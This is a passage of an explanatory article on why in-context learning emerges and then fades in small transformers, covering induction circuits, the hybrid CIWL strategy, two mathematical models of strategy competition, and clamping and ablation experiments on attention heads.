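# Freezing, ablating and transplanting subcircuits to test whether transformer strategies compete for shared components

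## In-context and in-weights learning, and the question of why one replaces the other

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, takes in a sequence of items, such as words or images, and predicts what should follow. It can often reach the right prediction either by reading the answer off the sequence (in-context learning) or by recalling an association stored in its weights during training (in-weights learning). In small transformers trained on tasks that both strategies solve, researchers have repeatedly seen in-context learning appear first and then fade while the training error kept falling. They disagree about why it fades. Some suspect that the two strategies need the same internal parts in different states, so that one dismantles the other as it develops. To test this, researchers hold parts of a network fixed during training (freezing), remove them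 (ablation) or move them into another training run (transplanting), and then see which strategy still forms.

### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each item in the sequence, or token, into a vector. Each layer then reads from these vectors and adds its result back to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running sum at each position the residual stream. After the last layer, a step called the unembedding turns the final vector into a score for each possible output.

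An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, each moving information from one position to another. A head compares the receiving position's query vector with the key vector of each position it can attend to, and attends most to the position whose key best fits the query. A function called softmax turns the fits into weights that sum to one. The head moves information in the form of a separate vector, the value, computed from the attended position. Most transformers also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position on its own, but much of the work on this question leaves them out because attention-only networks are far easier to analyze.

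Elhage and colleagues point out that attention heads add to the residual stream independently and can write into separate subspaces without interacting, but they also expect the stream's limited width to be in high demand. The architecture alone therefore does not determine whether two strategies will interfere with each other.

### Two strategies and a hybrid

Suppose a network sees a picture of a handwritten character X, the label 24, a picture of another character Y, the label 25, and then a new picture of X, which it must label. In-context learning (ICL) means solving the task from information in the current input, without changing the weights. Here, the network finds the earlier X and copies the label beside it. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations stored in the weights during training. If X had the label 24 in thousands of training sequences, the network can answer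 24 even when the context contains no earlier X. Both strategies give the same answer on this sequence, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the network used.

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) describe a hybrid strategy that they named context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL). The weights store the fact that X goes with 24, but the network can copy the label 24 only if it appears somewhere in the context. The label can be next to any picture.

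### The induction circuit, step by step

The best understood mechanism for ICL is a pair of attention heads in different layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that such pairs might carry out most in-context learning in large transformers, though they rated their evidence as strong and causal only for small attention-only models. (They also used the term more broadly than the labelling task does, measuring ICL as the drop in prediction error between early and late tokens of a text.)

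*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the circuit with the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", where A and B are pictures and 0 and 1 are their labels. The correct continuation is 0.

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each label to the item just before it. It copies information about A into position 2, which holds the label 0, and information about B into position 4, which holds the label 1. The residual stream at position 2 then encodes both the current token, 0, and the previous token, A, in a single vector.

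The induction head is in the second layer and acts at position 5, the final A. Its query matches keys marked "preceded by A", so it matches the key at position 2 but not the one at position 4. Singh and colleagues measure how well this matching works by subtracting the attention that position 5 gives to the wrong label from the attention it gives to the right one.

The head then copies the label's identity from the value at position 2 into the residual stream at position 5, and the unembedding turns it into a high score for 0.

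The induction circuit needs more than one layer. As *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains, the item to be copied and the second A initially share no information, so an earlier layer has to add the trace of A to that item. Neither head seems to be of much use without the other, and Singh and colleagues link this dependence to how suddenly induction circuits tend to appear during training. Once formed, the circuit works for any A and any label, including combinations that were not in the training data.

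CIWL needs a simpler circuit than ICL. It can use what Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram, a stored rule of the form "24 earlier, X now, so 24 next", in which a head attends directly from the query to the matching label. Singh and colleagues (2025) confirmed that a one-layer transformer learns CIWL as well as a two-layer one does, but never develops ICL. In two-layer networks, CIWL still comes to depend on both layers, and the switch from ICL to CIWL happens mainly in the first, which the layer-swapping experiments examine.

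### The task and its four tests

Most of the interventions come from the 2025 study, which used a deliberately small setting. Its images come from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 examples of each character. Singh and colleagues expanded the 1,623 classes to 12,984 by flipping and rotating the images, and trained on 12,800 of them, each with its own fixed label. A separate pretrained network converted every image into a vector beforehand.

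Each training sequence consists of two picture-label pairs and a query picture, and one of the pairs always comes from the same class as the query. Such sequences are called bursty, after the tendency of a rare word to appear several times in one document and hardly at all elsewhere. ICL can solve every sequence because the matching pair is always present, and in-weights strategies can too because each class always has the same label.

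The network is a transformer with two attention layers of eight heads each, no MLPs, and a 64-dimensional residual stream. That leaves little room for 12,800 associations, and Singh and colleagues suspect that the heads store them in overlapping form. The network developed ICL only when it learned its own position encodings, and not with two other standard encodings.

Because both strategies give the right answer on the training data, telling them apart requires sequences on which they differ. Suppose training has paired X with 24, Y with 25 and Z with 26. The four tests then look like this:

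| Test | Context | Query | Correct answer | Score with ICL alone | Score with CIWL alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICL | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| IWL | Y 25, Z 26 | X | 24 | no better than chance | no better than chance |
| CIWL | Y 24, Z 26 | X | 24 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

For the ICL, CIWL and Flip tests, the experimenters compare only the network's scores for the two labels in the context, so chance accuracy is 50%. In the IWL test, the correct label is not in the context and the network has to choose among all 12,800 labels, so chance accuracy is about 0.008%.

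The ICL test replaces the familiar labels with 0 and 1, which makes stored associations useless. A high score on the CIWL test shows that the network uses stored associations, but pure IWL would also produce one, so it indicates the hybrid only when the IWL score stays at the floor. In the Flip test, the context gives one answer and the weights give another. The score measures which strategy controls the output, but gives little evidence of whether the other strategy is still present. A Flip score of 0.5 can mean an even balance or, early in training, a network that picks between the two labels at random, so the scores need to be read together.

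### The course of the standard run

The ICL score is flat at first, then climbs as the second-layer circuit forms. The Flip score rises with it to a peak, where the network mostly follows the context even when it conflicts with stored associations. ICL and CIWL coexist from about 3 million to about 20 million training sequences (roughly updates 94,000 to 625,000, at 32 sequences per update), while the Flip score falls past 0.5 towards zero. In the end ICL is gone, and the network scores 98.7% on the CIWL test.

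The network shows almost no pure IWL. Singh and colleagues trained it for sixteen times as long as the plotted run, and its accuracy on the IWL test was only 0.08%, which is ten times chance but still close to zero. They did find a weak form of IWL. When they switched off every attention head, so that the query's own vector went straight to the output, the network still preferred the right label to a random other one 62% of the time. Removing this direct path while leaving the heads intact lowered accuracy on the CIWL test by only two percentage points, so the path plays a minor part. The older description of the change, in which ICL gives way to IWL, is therefore slightly inaccurate for this network, because it still copies its answer from the context even at the end of training.

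The pattern held across random seeds, with some variation in timing, but depended more on the data. With 1,600 classes and only five examples of each, ICL never emerged. Adding MLPs to the network changed little in the main setting, but in a variant with five examples per class, ICL faded and then came back. Partly for that reason, the experimenters restricted their main analysis to attention-only networks, so its results may not apply to transformers in general.

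### How the fading came to light

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) gave the contrast between the two kinds of learning its present experimental form. They looked to the statistics of the data to explain why language models acquire ICL without being trained for it. Their sequences had eight picture-label pairs before the query, and their standard network had twelve layers. ICL grew stronger when more of the sequences were bursty, when there were more classes, each of them therefore rarer, and when the pictures within a class varied more. The last result surprised them because variation makes the task harder, but variation apparently hampers IWL more than ICL.

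In nearly all these experiments, whatever strengthened one strategy weakened the other. The exception was skewed data, in which a few classes are very common and most are rare, as words are in natural language. At a moderate skew, the network learned the common classes in its weights and still used ICL for new ones. Chan and colleagues also noted in passing that some models lost an early tendency towards ICL as training continued.

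Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this fading directly in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*. In the earlier work, ICL faded when training included some sequences whose context held no match for the query. ICL cannot solve those, so IWL was bound to grow. The 2023 experiments used only bursty sequences, where ICL suffices, and most ran for up to 50 million steps, whereas Chan and colleagues had stopped at 500,000. ICL still rose, peaked and slowly disappeared, while the training loss fell throughout, so the loss alone would not have revealed the change. Making the network deeper did not consistently help preserve ICL, and adding classes only slowed its decline. A later paper by another group, *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), reports the same early rise and gradual decline on a fixed-label Omniglot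 task.

The 2023 paper also made the first case for competition. In wider networks, ICL peaked higher and faded more slowly, as one would expect if the strategies were competing for limited space in the residual stream. Width might also simply make a network better at ICL, so Singh and colleagues tested this by training further networks on data that only one of the strategies could solve. Extra width reliably improved IWL but not ICL. This is decent evidence for competition, because a network that is better at IWL should, if anything, drop ICL sooner. But it is indirect, since widening a network changes everything in it at once.

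The other evidence came from weight decay, a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. Applying it to the MLPs or the image encoder made ICL last longer, but applying it to the attention layers alone did not. Other research locates stored associations in MLPs, which suggests that the penalty prolonged ICL by holding back IWL. But almost any theory predicts this result, because holding back whatever replaces ICL would make ICL last longer whether or not the two compete for shared components.

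### Three explanations, and why training curves cannot choose between them

"Competition" has meant different things in this literature, and it helps to pull them apart before any equations come in.

Strategies compete for components when they need the same heads or weights in incompatible states. A head's attention weights sum to one, so a head that gives nearly all its attention to the preceding token has little left for other tokens. If ICL needs the head in that state and CIWL needs it in another, the head can support only one of them.

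ICL and IWL can compete through the loss without sharing any components. Training adjusts weights in response to the remaining error, so once ICL answers most training sequences correctly, little error is left to drive the learning of stored associations, and vice versa. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) describes competing ICL and IWL circuits in a very small two-layer network, where learning concentrated on four directions in the weights, three serving ICL and one serving IWL. This would be consistent with competition through the loss, but distinct directions can belong to the same head, so the circuits could still share components.

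The simplest explanation is that the strategies form at different rates, and that this alone decides which appears first. Every training sequence gives practice in the general rule of match and copy, whereas the association for a given class gets direct practice only when that class is the query. In the standard run, this happens about 230 times per class over the first 3 million sequences. Nguyen and Reddy's *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) gives this kind of explanation in its title, but for a change in the opposite direction.

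None of the three accounts explains by itself why the later strategy replaces the earlier one. A difference in speed explains which strategy appears first, but not why it later disappears. A shrinking error stops a circuit from growing, but does not obviously dismantle one that already exists. Competition for a shared head does not determine which strategy ends up using it. Each account needs an additional reason, such as Singh and colleagues' 2023 suggestion that attention never matches perfectly, so ICL always leaves a small error that stored associations can remove. The accounts can also be combined, as they are in the 2025 study, which adds that sharing parts can help a strategy as well as hurt it.

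The list may not be complete. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) treats transience as underfitting. In this account, the model moves toward the memorising solution throughout training, and the simplified version it learns first happens to approximate the general solution. The model would then be learning a single solution in increasing detail, with no second strategy competing against it. The argument concerns training on a finite set of tasks, and it is unclear how much of it applies to a network where two mechanisms measurably coexist for millions of sequences.

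An ordinary training curve is of little help here, because ICL would rise and then fall as another strategy replaced it whether the later circuit took over the earlier one's heads, removed the error that had sustained it, or simply formed later and fit the data better. Inspecting the network at successive checkpoints adds detail, but Singh and colleagues (2024) class such evidence as correlational, since everything in the network is changing at the same time. The accounts differ only in what they predict would happen if training were altered. If speed is all that matters, preventing ICL from forming should not change when CIWL forms. If the two strategies compete, whether for heads or through the loss, preventing ICL should make CIWL form sooner. If they need the same head in different states, freezing that head in the state that serves ICL should keep CIWL from taking over. If only the loss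 connects them, CIWL should still be able to grow elsewhere in the network, though slowly.

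## Two mathematical models: separate parts and shared parts

Two small mathematical models reproduce the rise and fall of ICL from opposite assumptions about whether strategies share parts of a network. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy give each strategy its own parameters, so one strategy can hold back the other only by removing the error the other would learn from. In their 2025 study, Singh and colleagues let the strategies share two of their three parts and add a penalty for building both remaining parts. Because both models produce transience, they are useful mainly for making explicit what must be assumed for ICL to fade.

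### A head and an MLP whose outputs add

Nguyen and Reddy simplified the labelling task. Before training, they draw K items, each a random vector with 63 components, and randomly assign each a permanent label, +1 or −1. A training sequence contains N = 100 of these items with their labels, followed by an unlabelled target item. The target always repeats an item from the context, so the network can either copy the label (ICL) or recall it (IWL). Each token carries both an item and its label, so one attention layer can match and copy without a previous-token head. With only two labels, nearly every context contains both, so there is little difference between IWL and CIWL.

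Their network has one attention layer followed by a three-layer MLP. When K was well below 10,000, it memorised the labels and never acquired ICL. When K was well above 10,000, it acquired ICL and showed no IWL. The change was sharp. Nguyen and Reddy compared two possible explanations. The network might have too many labels to memorise and so have to rely on the context, or it might be able to memorise them all but learn to copy first.

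To do so they replaced the transformer with a simpler model that rests on two assumptions. The attention head and the MLP each produce their own logit (a raw score, positive for the label +1 and negative for −1), and the model adds the two. And two numbers, β and w, capture everything that matters about the head's learning. The head's logit is

z(head) = w · Σⱼ pⱼ ℓⱼ, with pⱼ = exp(β xⱼ·x) / Σₖ exp(β xₖ·x)

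Here x is the target, xⱼ is the j-th item in the context and ℓⱼ is its label. The product xⱼ·x is close to 1 if the item is a copy of the target and close to 0 otherwise. The item receives a share pⱼ of the attention, and β determines how sharply the head singles out the match. At β = 0, each of the 100 items gets 1% of the attention, while at β = 10 the match gets 99.6%. The attended label affects the output more strongly when w is larger. The logistic function σ turns the sum of the two logits into a probability. ICL needs both β and w to be large.

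### How memorising slows ICL without sharing a part with it

At the start of training β and w are close to zero. Nguyen and Reddy approximate the loss in this region and derive how gradient descent changes the two numbers:

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w)

dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β

Time, t, is proportional to the number of training updates. c₁ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. It is about 0.5 when the MLP has learned no pairs and 0 when it has memorised them all. c₂ also depends only on the MLP. It rises from about 0.5 to 1 as the MLP learns, and slightly slows the growth of w. The division by N reflects the weak signal at first, when the one useful item gets only a hundredth of the attention.

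β grows only when w is positive, and w grows faster as β rises. This feedback produces a long plateau and then a sudden jump, which is how ICL appeared in the transformer. But c₁ multiplies both equations, so whatever the MLP memorises slows the head's learning. Until ICL has formed, the head contributes too little to the output to have a comparable effect on the MLP.

Take N = 100, β = 0 and w = 0.1. Before the MLP has learned anything, c₁ and c₂ are both 0.5, so c₁/N is 0.005. Then w grows at 0.005 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.00475 per unit of time, and β at 0.005 × 0.1 = 0.0005. Once the MLP has memorised enough to bring c₁ down to 0.05, c₂ is 0.95 if it has memorised all items equally well. With β and w unchanged, their growth rates are now about 0.00045 and 0.00005, so the head learns roughly ten times more slowly.

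The delay adds up over training. In Nguyen and Reddy's approximate solution, a head that starts at w = 0 acquires ICL once the integral of 2c₁ over time reaches N√(2π)e^(−β₀), where β₀ is the starting value of β. For N = 100 and β₀ = 0, this is about 251. If the MLP learns nothing, the integral grows by 1 per unit of time, so ICL takes about 251 units. If c₁ dropped to 0.05 when the integral was halfway to 251, the second half would take about 1,250 units instead of 125. If c₁ fell to zero soon enough, the integral would never reach 251 and ICL would never form.

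This is competition purely through the loss, and a later theorem gives it stronger support. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* proves a similar result for its two-layer network, where ICL and IWL have separate directions in the weights. Once the network has learned the associations, the gradient that builds the induction circuit shrinks to a fraction f_r + (1 − f_r)f_v of its former size. Here f_r is the share of queries about tokens too rare to memorise, and f_v is how often a common token has a different partner from its usual one. If both are 10%, the induction circuit gets 19% of the gradient it would otherwise have had. The proof relies on idealised embeddings and a very large vocabulary. It covers only the case where IWL forms first and holds back ICL, not the case where an established ICL circuit fades.

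### Telling a slow learner from a full one

Nguyen and Reddy can also use the running total of 2c₁ to test the storage explanation. If the MLP can never memorise all K pairs, c₁ stays above zero, the total grows without limit, and the network always acquires ICL eventually. They call such a network capacity-constrained. If the total levels off, the MLP can memorise every pair, and the outcome depends on whether the head reaches its target before the MLP finishes memorising.

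They trained MLPs separately on sets of 500 to 50,000 pairs and found a finite total for every set. Relative speed, rather than storage, therefore explains the transition near 10,000 pairs in this network. The final total grew roughly as K^0.7, so ten times as many pairs took only about five times as long to memorise. Skewed data can also keep the total growing, because when a few pairs are very common and most are rare, the rare ones keep the loss from reaching zero. This fits Chan and colleagues' earlier finding that skewed data favour ICL.

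Close to the threshold, the random starting weights determine whether a network acquires ICL. The time to acquire it depends exponentially on β₀: with N = 100, it is about 205 units for β₀ = 0.2 and about 306 for β₀ = −0.2. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks with K = 9,666 that differed only in their random seeds. Some acquired ICL early, others never did, and few acquired it late. The equations explain this pattern, because the total rises quickly while c₁ is large and then flattens, so a run that hasn't reached its target early is unlikely to reach it later.

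Several of the model's predictions held in the original transformer. The most impressive is how the threshold in K grows with the context length N. From the exponent of 0.7 measured in the separate MLPs, the theory predicts growth as N^1.43, and in the transformer the threshold grew as N^1.41. Another prediction concerns the balance of labels. In an ordinary context, one label is usually in a slight majority, and the target is slightly more likely to have that label. In the theory, this bias pushes w in the right direction at the start. When the bias was removed by giving every context exactly 50 items of each label, many more runs failed to acquire ICL, as predicted.

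These successes do not prove that the two strategies have separate parts. In the transformer, the head's output passes through the MLP, so the same hidden units could serve both. Nguyen and Reddy describe their minimal model as phenomenological and say that they did not derive it from the transformer. Their closest check on independence compares losses on the ICL and IWL tests. A network that relies on copying has a small loss, about e^(−w), when the context contains a match. Without a match, it copies an arbitrary label, which is wrong half the time, and its average loss is about w/2. If the logits add independently, a loss of 0.01 on the ICL test should therefore go with a loss of about 2.3 on the IWL test. Runs in which ICL faded followed this relation closely, which is good evidence that the contributions add at the output. The two circuits could still share units earlier in the network.

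The result also does not rule out storage limits elsewhere. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) reports two thresholds in a task built on Markov chains, a lower one set by speed and a higher one set by storage.

### Why ICL fades when the parts are separate

Once ICL has formed in the additive model, Nguyen and Reddy find that

dw/dt = c₃e^(−w) − λw

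c₃ starts near 1 and falls as the MLP memorises more of the labels. The first term increases w in response to the remaining error. The constant λ sets the strength of the regularisation, a penalty that steadily shrinks w towards zero. If λ is zero, w keeps growing, ever more slowly, and ICL never fades even if the MLP memorises all the labels.

With λ above zero, w settles where the two terms balance. For λ = 0.001, w settles at about 5.2 while c₃ is 1, 3.4 when c₃ has fallen to 0.1, and 1.7 when c₃ is 0.01. By the time c₃ is as small as λ, w is around 0.6 and ICL has largely gone, though the approximation is rough by then. Meanwhile, the MLP learns very slowly because ICL leaves it little error to learn from, only about half a percent of what it would have without ICL when w = 5.2. This explains why ICL can take so much longer to fade than to rise.

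In the transformer, ICL faded only when Nguyen and Reddy regularised the attention head more heavily than the MLP, and it faded sooner when they regularised attention more strongly. To make ICL fade in fewer updates in the minimal model, they set the penalty on β and w to 0.001, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ in the standard setting. On this account, ICL is no longer needed once the model has memorised, and the uneven regularisation then gradually removes it.

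The model requires regularisation, which limits the cases it can explain. Singh and colleagues (2025) report using the Adam optimiser and mention no weight decay, yet ICL disappeared completely from their network. If they used none, something other than a constant pull towards zero must have dismantled the circuit, possibly a conflict over shared components.

### A model in which two parts are shared

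Singh and colleagues had evidence from swapping layers that ICL and CIWL use nearly the same second layer but need the first layer in different states. They based a model with four vectors on this evidence. Both strategies need vectors b and c, which represent the second layer. ICL also needs a, and CIWL also needs d, where a and d represent the two roles the first layer can play. The model extends an earlier one in which three vectors represent the parts of a single circuit.

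Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to reduce the loss

L = (E₁ + μ₁) × E₂ + α‖a ⊗ d‖²

where

E₁ = ‖a∗ ⊗ b∗ ⊗ c∗ − a ⊗ b ⊗ c‖² is the error of ICL, and

E₂ = ‖d∗ ⊗ b∗ ⊗ c∗ − d ⊗ b ⊗ c‖² is the error of CIWL.

The starred vectors are the fixed values the network has to learn. The symbol ⊗ stands for the tensor product, which multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, and ‖·‖² adds up the squares of the results. If any vector in a product is zero, the whole product is zero, so a circuit in this model works only if all of its parts do.

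The two errors multiply because either strategy can solve the task. If μ₁ is zero, bringing either error to zero removes the first term of the loss. The bias μ₁ represents an error that ICL can't eliminate, so any positive value makes CIWL the better strategy in the long run. The competition term represents the first layer's inability to serve both strategies at once. It is smallest when a or d is zero, and α sets its strength. When μ₁ and α are positive, the loss is lowest with b, c and d at their target values and a at zero.

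Because of the product, the gradient that trains CIWL through its own error is multiplied by E₁ + μ₁. If μ₁ = 0.1, the multiplier falls from 1.1 to 0.1 as E₁ falls from 1 to 0, so CIWL's learning signal becomes eleven times weaker. In this model, the strategies therefore compete through the loss as well as for components, but progress on b and c by either strategy helps the other.

For the simulation, Singh and colleagues gave a, b and c 20 entries each and d 160. Longer vectors take more time to learn, which makes CIWL the slower strategy. They set μ₁ and α to 0.1 and started all entries at random values. After a plateau, ICL's error dropped quickly as a, b and c approached their targets. Then d slowly formed, the competition term drove a back to zero, and ICL's error rose again while CIWL's fell. Twelve random seeds gave broadly similar results with different timing, although some runs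 never left the first plateau. With μ₁ at zero, ICL formed first and stayed, and d shrank to zero.

### What the competition term assumes

The simulation shows that competition for a component, together with the model's other ingredients, is enough to produce transience. It can't show that such competition occurs in a transformer, because Singh and colleagues wrote the competition into the loss.

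The term α‖a ⊗ d‖² equals α‖a‖²‖d‖², so it acts on a as ordinary regularisation whose strength grows with the size of d. It plays the same role as λ in the additive model, except that the penalty on ICL grows as CIWL develops. If α were zero, nothing would systematically drive a away from its target. The first term of the loss pulls a towards the target as long as b and c are in place, and this pull fades as E₂ approaches zero. ICL would then remain in the network as an intact but unused circuit. Both models therefore need an additional term to dismantle ICL, which is the λ term in the additive model and the α term in this one.

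In the simulation of the shared-vector model, CIWL briefly got worse at around 5,000 iterations, when ICL was almost fully learned, and then improved again. Singh and colleagues went back to the transformer and found a similar dip in its loss on the CIWL test. They say they don't fully understand the dip, and suspect that the competition term sets CIWL back while ICL is forming. Nobody was trying to fit the dip, so it gives the model some support beyond the curve the model was meant to reproduce, but a single small dip is compatible with many models.

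Competition for layers can also arise without a special term in the loss. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* studies a three-layer transformer with one head per layer. Any two layers can form an induction circuit, so there are three possible circuits. Two of them use the first layer as a previous-token head and place the induction head in different later layers. These two conflict little, and as the starting weights vary, the winner changes gradually from one to the other. The circuit made of the second and third layers needs those layers for different jobs, and here the winner changes very sharply.

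The paper interprets these boundaries as signs that circuits with a common part cooperate, while circuits that use a layer in different ways compete. A large initial weight belonging to the circuit in the last two layers could even help one of its two rivals indirectly, apparently by suppressing the other. This mix of cooperation and competition is close to the structure that Singh and colleagues assume. However, all three circuits perform ICL, so the result makes their assumption plausible but doesn't show that ICL and CIWL behave in the same way.

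### A test with identical pictures

According to the shared-vector model, ICL should persist if it forms first and is as good as CIWL in the long run. To test this, Singh and colleagues looked for what μ₁ might stand for in the real task.

The experimenters attributed ICL's disadvantage to variation within a class. To use ICL, the network has to match the query with a different picture of the same character, whereas CIWL matches the query with a label that never varies. They removed this disadvantage by putting the same picture as the query in the context. This made ICL more accurate but did not change the memorising task, because the training set still contained 20 pictures of each character.

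ICL now persisted in the small network. The network's score on the Flip test approached 1, so it followed the context to the end of training. When the pictures matched, ICL also showed no sign of declining in a transformer with 12 layers and MLPs, trained on sequences of eight picture-label pairs, three of which contained the query picture. This evidence is weaker because ICL had not completely faded in the unmodified run used for comparison.

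This is a success for the model, since it led to an intervention on the data that changed the outcome. But the experiment tests the bias μ₁, not the competition term α. If ICL no longer leaves an error for stored associations to remove, nothing in the loss favors replacing it with CIWL, whether or not the two need the same heads. The result is therefore as compatible with competition through the loss as with competition for shared heads.

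Identical items also don't preserve ICL in every network. In Nguyen and Reddy's task, the context always contains an exact copy of the target, yet ICL still fades when the attention head is under heavier regularisation. The two findings are compatible because the networks and training methods differ. They suggest that a circuit can be displaced for at least two reasons: the alternative leaves less error, or the circuit itself incurs a larger regularisation penalty.

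### Strategy choice as a matter of payoff and cost

*An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers* (Ku, Griffiths and Chan, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) gives a less detailed account of the network's internals. It compares IWL with genetic evolution and ICL with plasticity, an organism's ability to develop differently depending on its surroundings. Some biological traits first appear only in response to a cue and, after many generations of selection, develop without it. Ku and colleagues see the replacement of ICL by IWL as a parallel. They argue that how well each strategy eventually performs determines which one a network ends up with, and how hard each is to learn determines which comes first.

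In their version of the Omniglot task, each of 1,623 characters has one of two labels. They varied how often these labels change over training (stability) and how often the labels in the context are correct (reliability). Stable labels favoured IWL, and changing labels favoured ICL as long as the context was reliable. They varied the same two properties in a second task, where the network had to predict points on a sine curve from ten examples.

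The strategies appeared in a different order in each task. On Omniglot with permanent labels, ICL came first and was later replaced by IWL. With sine curves that changed moderately over training, IWL came first and ICL followed. To explain the difference, Ku and colleagues measured the total loss that a network accumulates over a whole training run (its prequential codelength). They measured this for each strategy on data that strongly favoured it: changing labels with a reliable context for ICL, and permanent labels with an uninformative context for IWL. In both tasks, the strategy with the lower total loss was the one that appeared first. ICL had the lower loss on Omniglot, because matching two pictures is easier than memorising 1,623 labels. IWL had the lower loss for sine curves, because storing one curve is easier than working out a new one from examples.

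These figures come from runs in which the rival strategy was of little use, so they roughly measure each strategy's own speed. Speed alone therefore seems enough to explain the order in which the strategies appear, without any interaction between them.

Ku and colleagues then made memorising much easier by reducing the number of Omniglot characters from 1,623 to 100, changing nothing else. In the standard setting, the network relied mainly on the context from early on. With 100 characters, the order reversed. The network first relied on its weights, with an ICL preference below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only later switched to the context.

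The late switch to ICL fits better than it first appears to with Nguyen and Reddy's finding that networks with few items never acquire ICL, because the labels in this experiment were not quite permanent. With the stability that Ku and colleagues chose, each character's label changes about 25 times over the 50,000 training steps. Stored labels keep going out of date, so some error always remains. In Nguyen and Reddy's equations, an error that never disappears keeps c₁ above zero, and ICL then forms eventually.

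The balance between a strategy's benefits and the difficulty of acquiring or maintaining it explains fading less well. When the context was always correct and the labels never changed, the network of Ku and colleagues still used ICL more than IWL at the end of training. They suggest that maintaining ICL puts almost no burden on a transformer, or that IWL is too hard to acquire when ICL already works. Their runs may also have been too short to show a change. They lasted 6.4 million sequences, whereas ICL disappeared from the small network in the 2025 study only after about 20 million, although the two set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison. When their Omniglot networks did move from ICL to IWL, the context contained errors, which would have given IWL a lasting advantage.

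Ku and colleagues describe the problem that a network faces and make no claim about its circuits, including whether ICL and IWL share heads. This generality is useful because fading also happens where the usual circuits are absent. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, point to transience in networks that never learn induction heads, including a one-layer transformer. An explanation based on previous-token and induction heads can't cover those cases, even if it is correct for the two-layer network. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues also distinguish their work from accounts that assume competition and then follow the gradients, because they want to explain where the competition comes from.

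### Predictions for three interventions

The predictions in the table below are derived from the definitions of the three explanations and do not appear in this form in any of the papers. Each entry assumes that only one cause is at work and that CIWL is the strategy that eventually wins.

Shared parts make a blocking experiment harder to interpret. In the shared-vector model, ICL slows CIWL through the competition term and the loss, but also speeds it up by training b and c. Blocking ICL removes both effects, and they could cancel out. If CIWL then formed at its usual time, this would not prove that the strategies are independent.

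A transplant mainly tests whether a part learned for one strategy can also work for the other. It is most informative when the part is placed in a model trained on data that only ICL can solve, because CIWL then can't interfere through the loss. Adding heads is the most direct way to relieve a shortage of components, as long as the new heads don't also change how fast each strategy learns.

| Intervention | Competition for components | Competition through the loss | Speed difference alone |
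|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking ICL throughout training | CIWL forms sooner because the heads it needs are free, unless it also loses help from ICL in building shared parts | CIWL forms sooner because more error is left to learn from | CIWL forms at its usual time |
| Transplanting a common part from a CIWL network, frozen, into a run that only ICL can solve | ICL forms faster if it can use the part in its present state, and fails if it needs a different state | ICL forms faster if it can use the part, and nothing holds it back because CIWL removes no error | ICL forms faster if it can use the part, because less remains to learn |
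| Adding spare heads | ICL fades more slowly or not at all, because each strategy can have its own heads | ICL fades much as before, because both strategies still learn from the same error | The order stays the same unless the new heads speed up one strategy more than the other |

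## Clamping parts of a network during training, and what it showed about induction heads

Testing predictions like these requires a way to hold one part of a network in a chosen state while the rest learns. Singh and colleagues developed one for their 2024 study of how induction circuits form, a year before their work on CIWL. They took the idea from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to switch chosen neurons on and off with light. They wanted to know why the circuit appears so suddenly and whether a network needs all the induction heads it develops.

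### The task and the normal course of training

The sequences had the same form as in the 2025 study, but the experimenters drew the labels at random for every sequence, so no picture had a fixed label for the weights to store. Most experiments used five labels and 50 Omniglot characters, with one picture of each character. Setting aside a fifth of the label pairs for testing left 78,400 different training sequences. The network again had two attention-only layers, each with eight heads numbered 0 to 7.

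Early in training, the loss settles at about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. By then the network has learned to answer with one of the two labels in the context but weights them about equally, so it is right half the time, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. After a long plateau, the loss drops abruptly and accuracy rises to 99.99%. The network also does well on 100 characters it has never seen and on label pairs not used in training, so it has not simply memorised the training sequences. During the drop, all eight heads in the second layer begin to attend to the correct label to some degree, Head 3 first and most strongly.

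### How a clamp works

In an ordinary training step, the program computes the network's activations layer by layer, measures the loss, and then works backwards to find how each weight should change. Singh and colleagues' software adds two inputs to the forward computation, a cache of replacement values and a mask that marks which activations to replace. The cached values overwrite the marked activations, and later layers use the replacements. The backward computation then runs as usual. Weights that influenced only the overwritten values get no gradient, because changing them no longer affects the loss, while all other weights keep learning.

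To supply a perfect previous-token head, a researcher can set the mask to mark the attention pattern of one head in the first layer, and fill the cache with a pattern in which every token attends only to the token before it. The head's query and key weights then have no effect, but it still has to learn what to copy and where in the residual stream to write it.

Clamping means replacing chosen activations in the same way on every forward pass from the start of training. The software can also make the replacement once, in a trained network, or remove a head by setting its output to zero. The replacement values can depend on the input, and some clamps need an extra forward pass to compute them.

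### Removing one head and keeping only one

The usual way to find out what a head does is to remove it from a trained network and measure how much performance drops. Singh and colleagues did this to each head in the second layer. Removing Head 3 lowered accuracy by about 1% (closer to 2% by another figure in the study), and removing any other head made virtually no difference.

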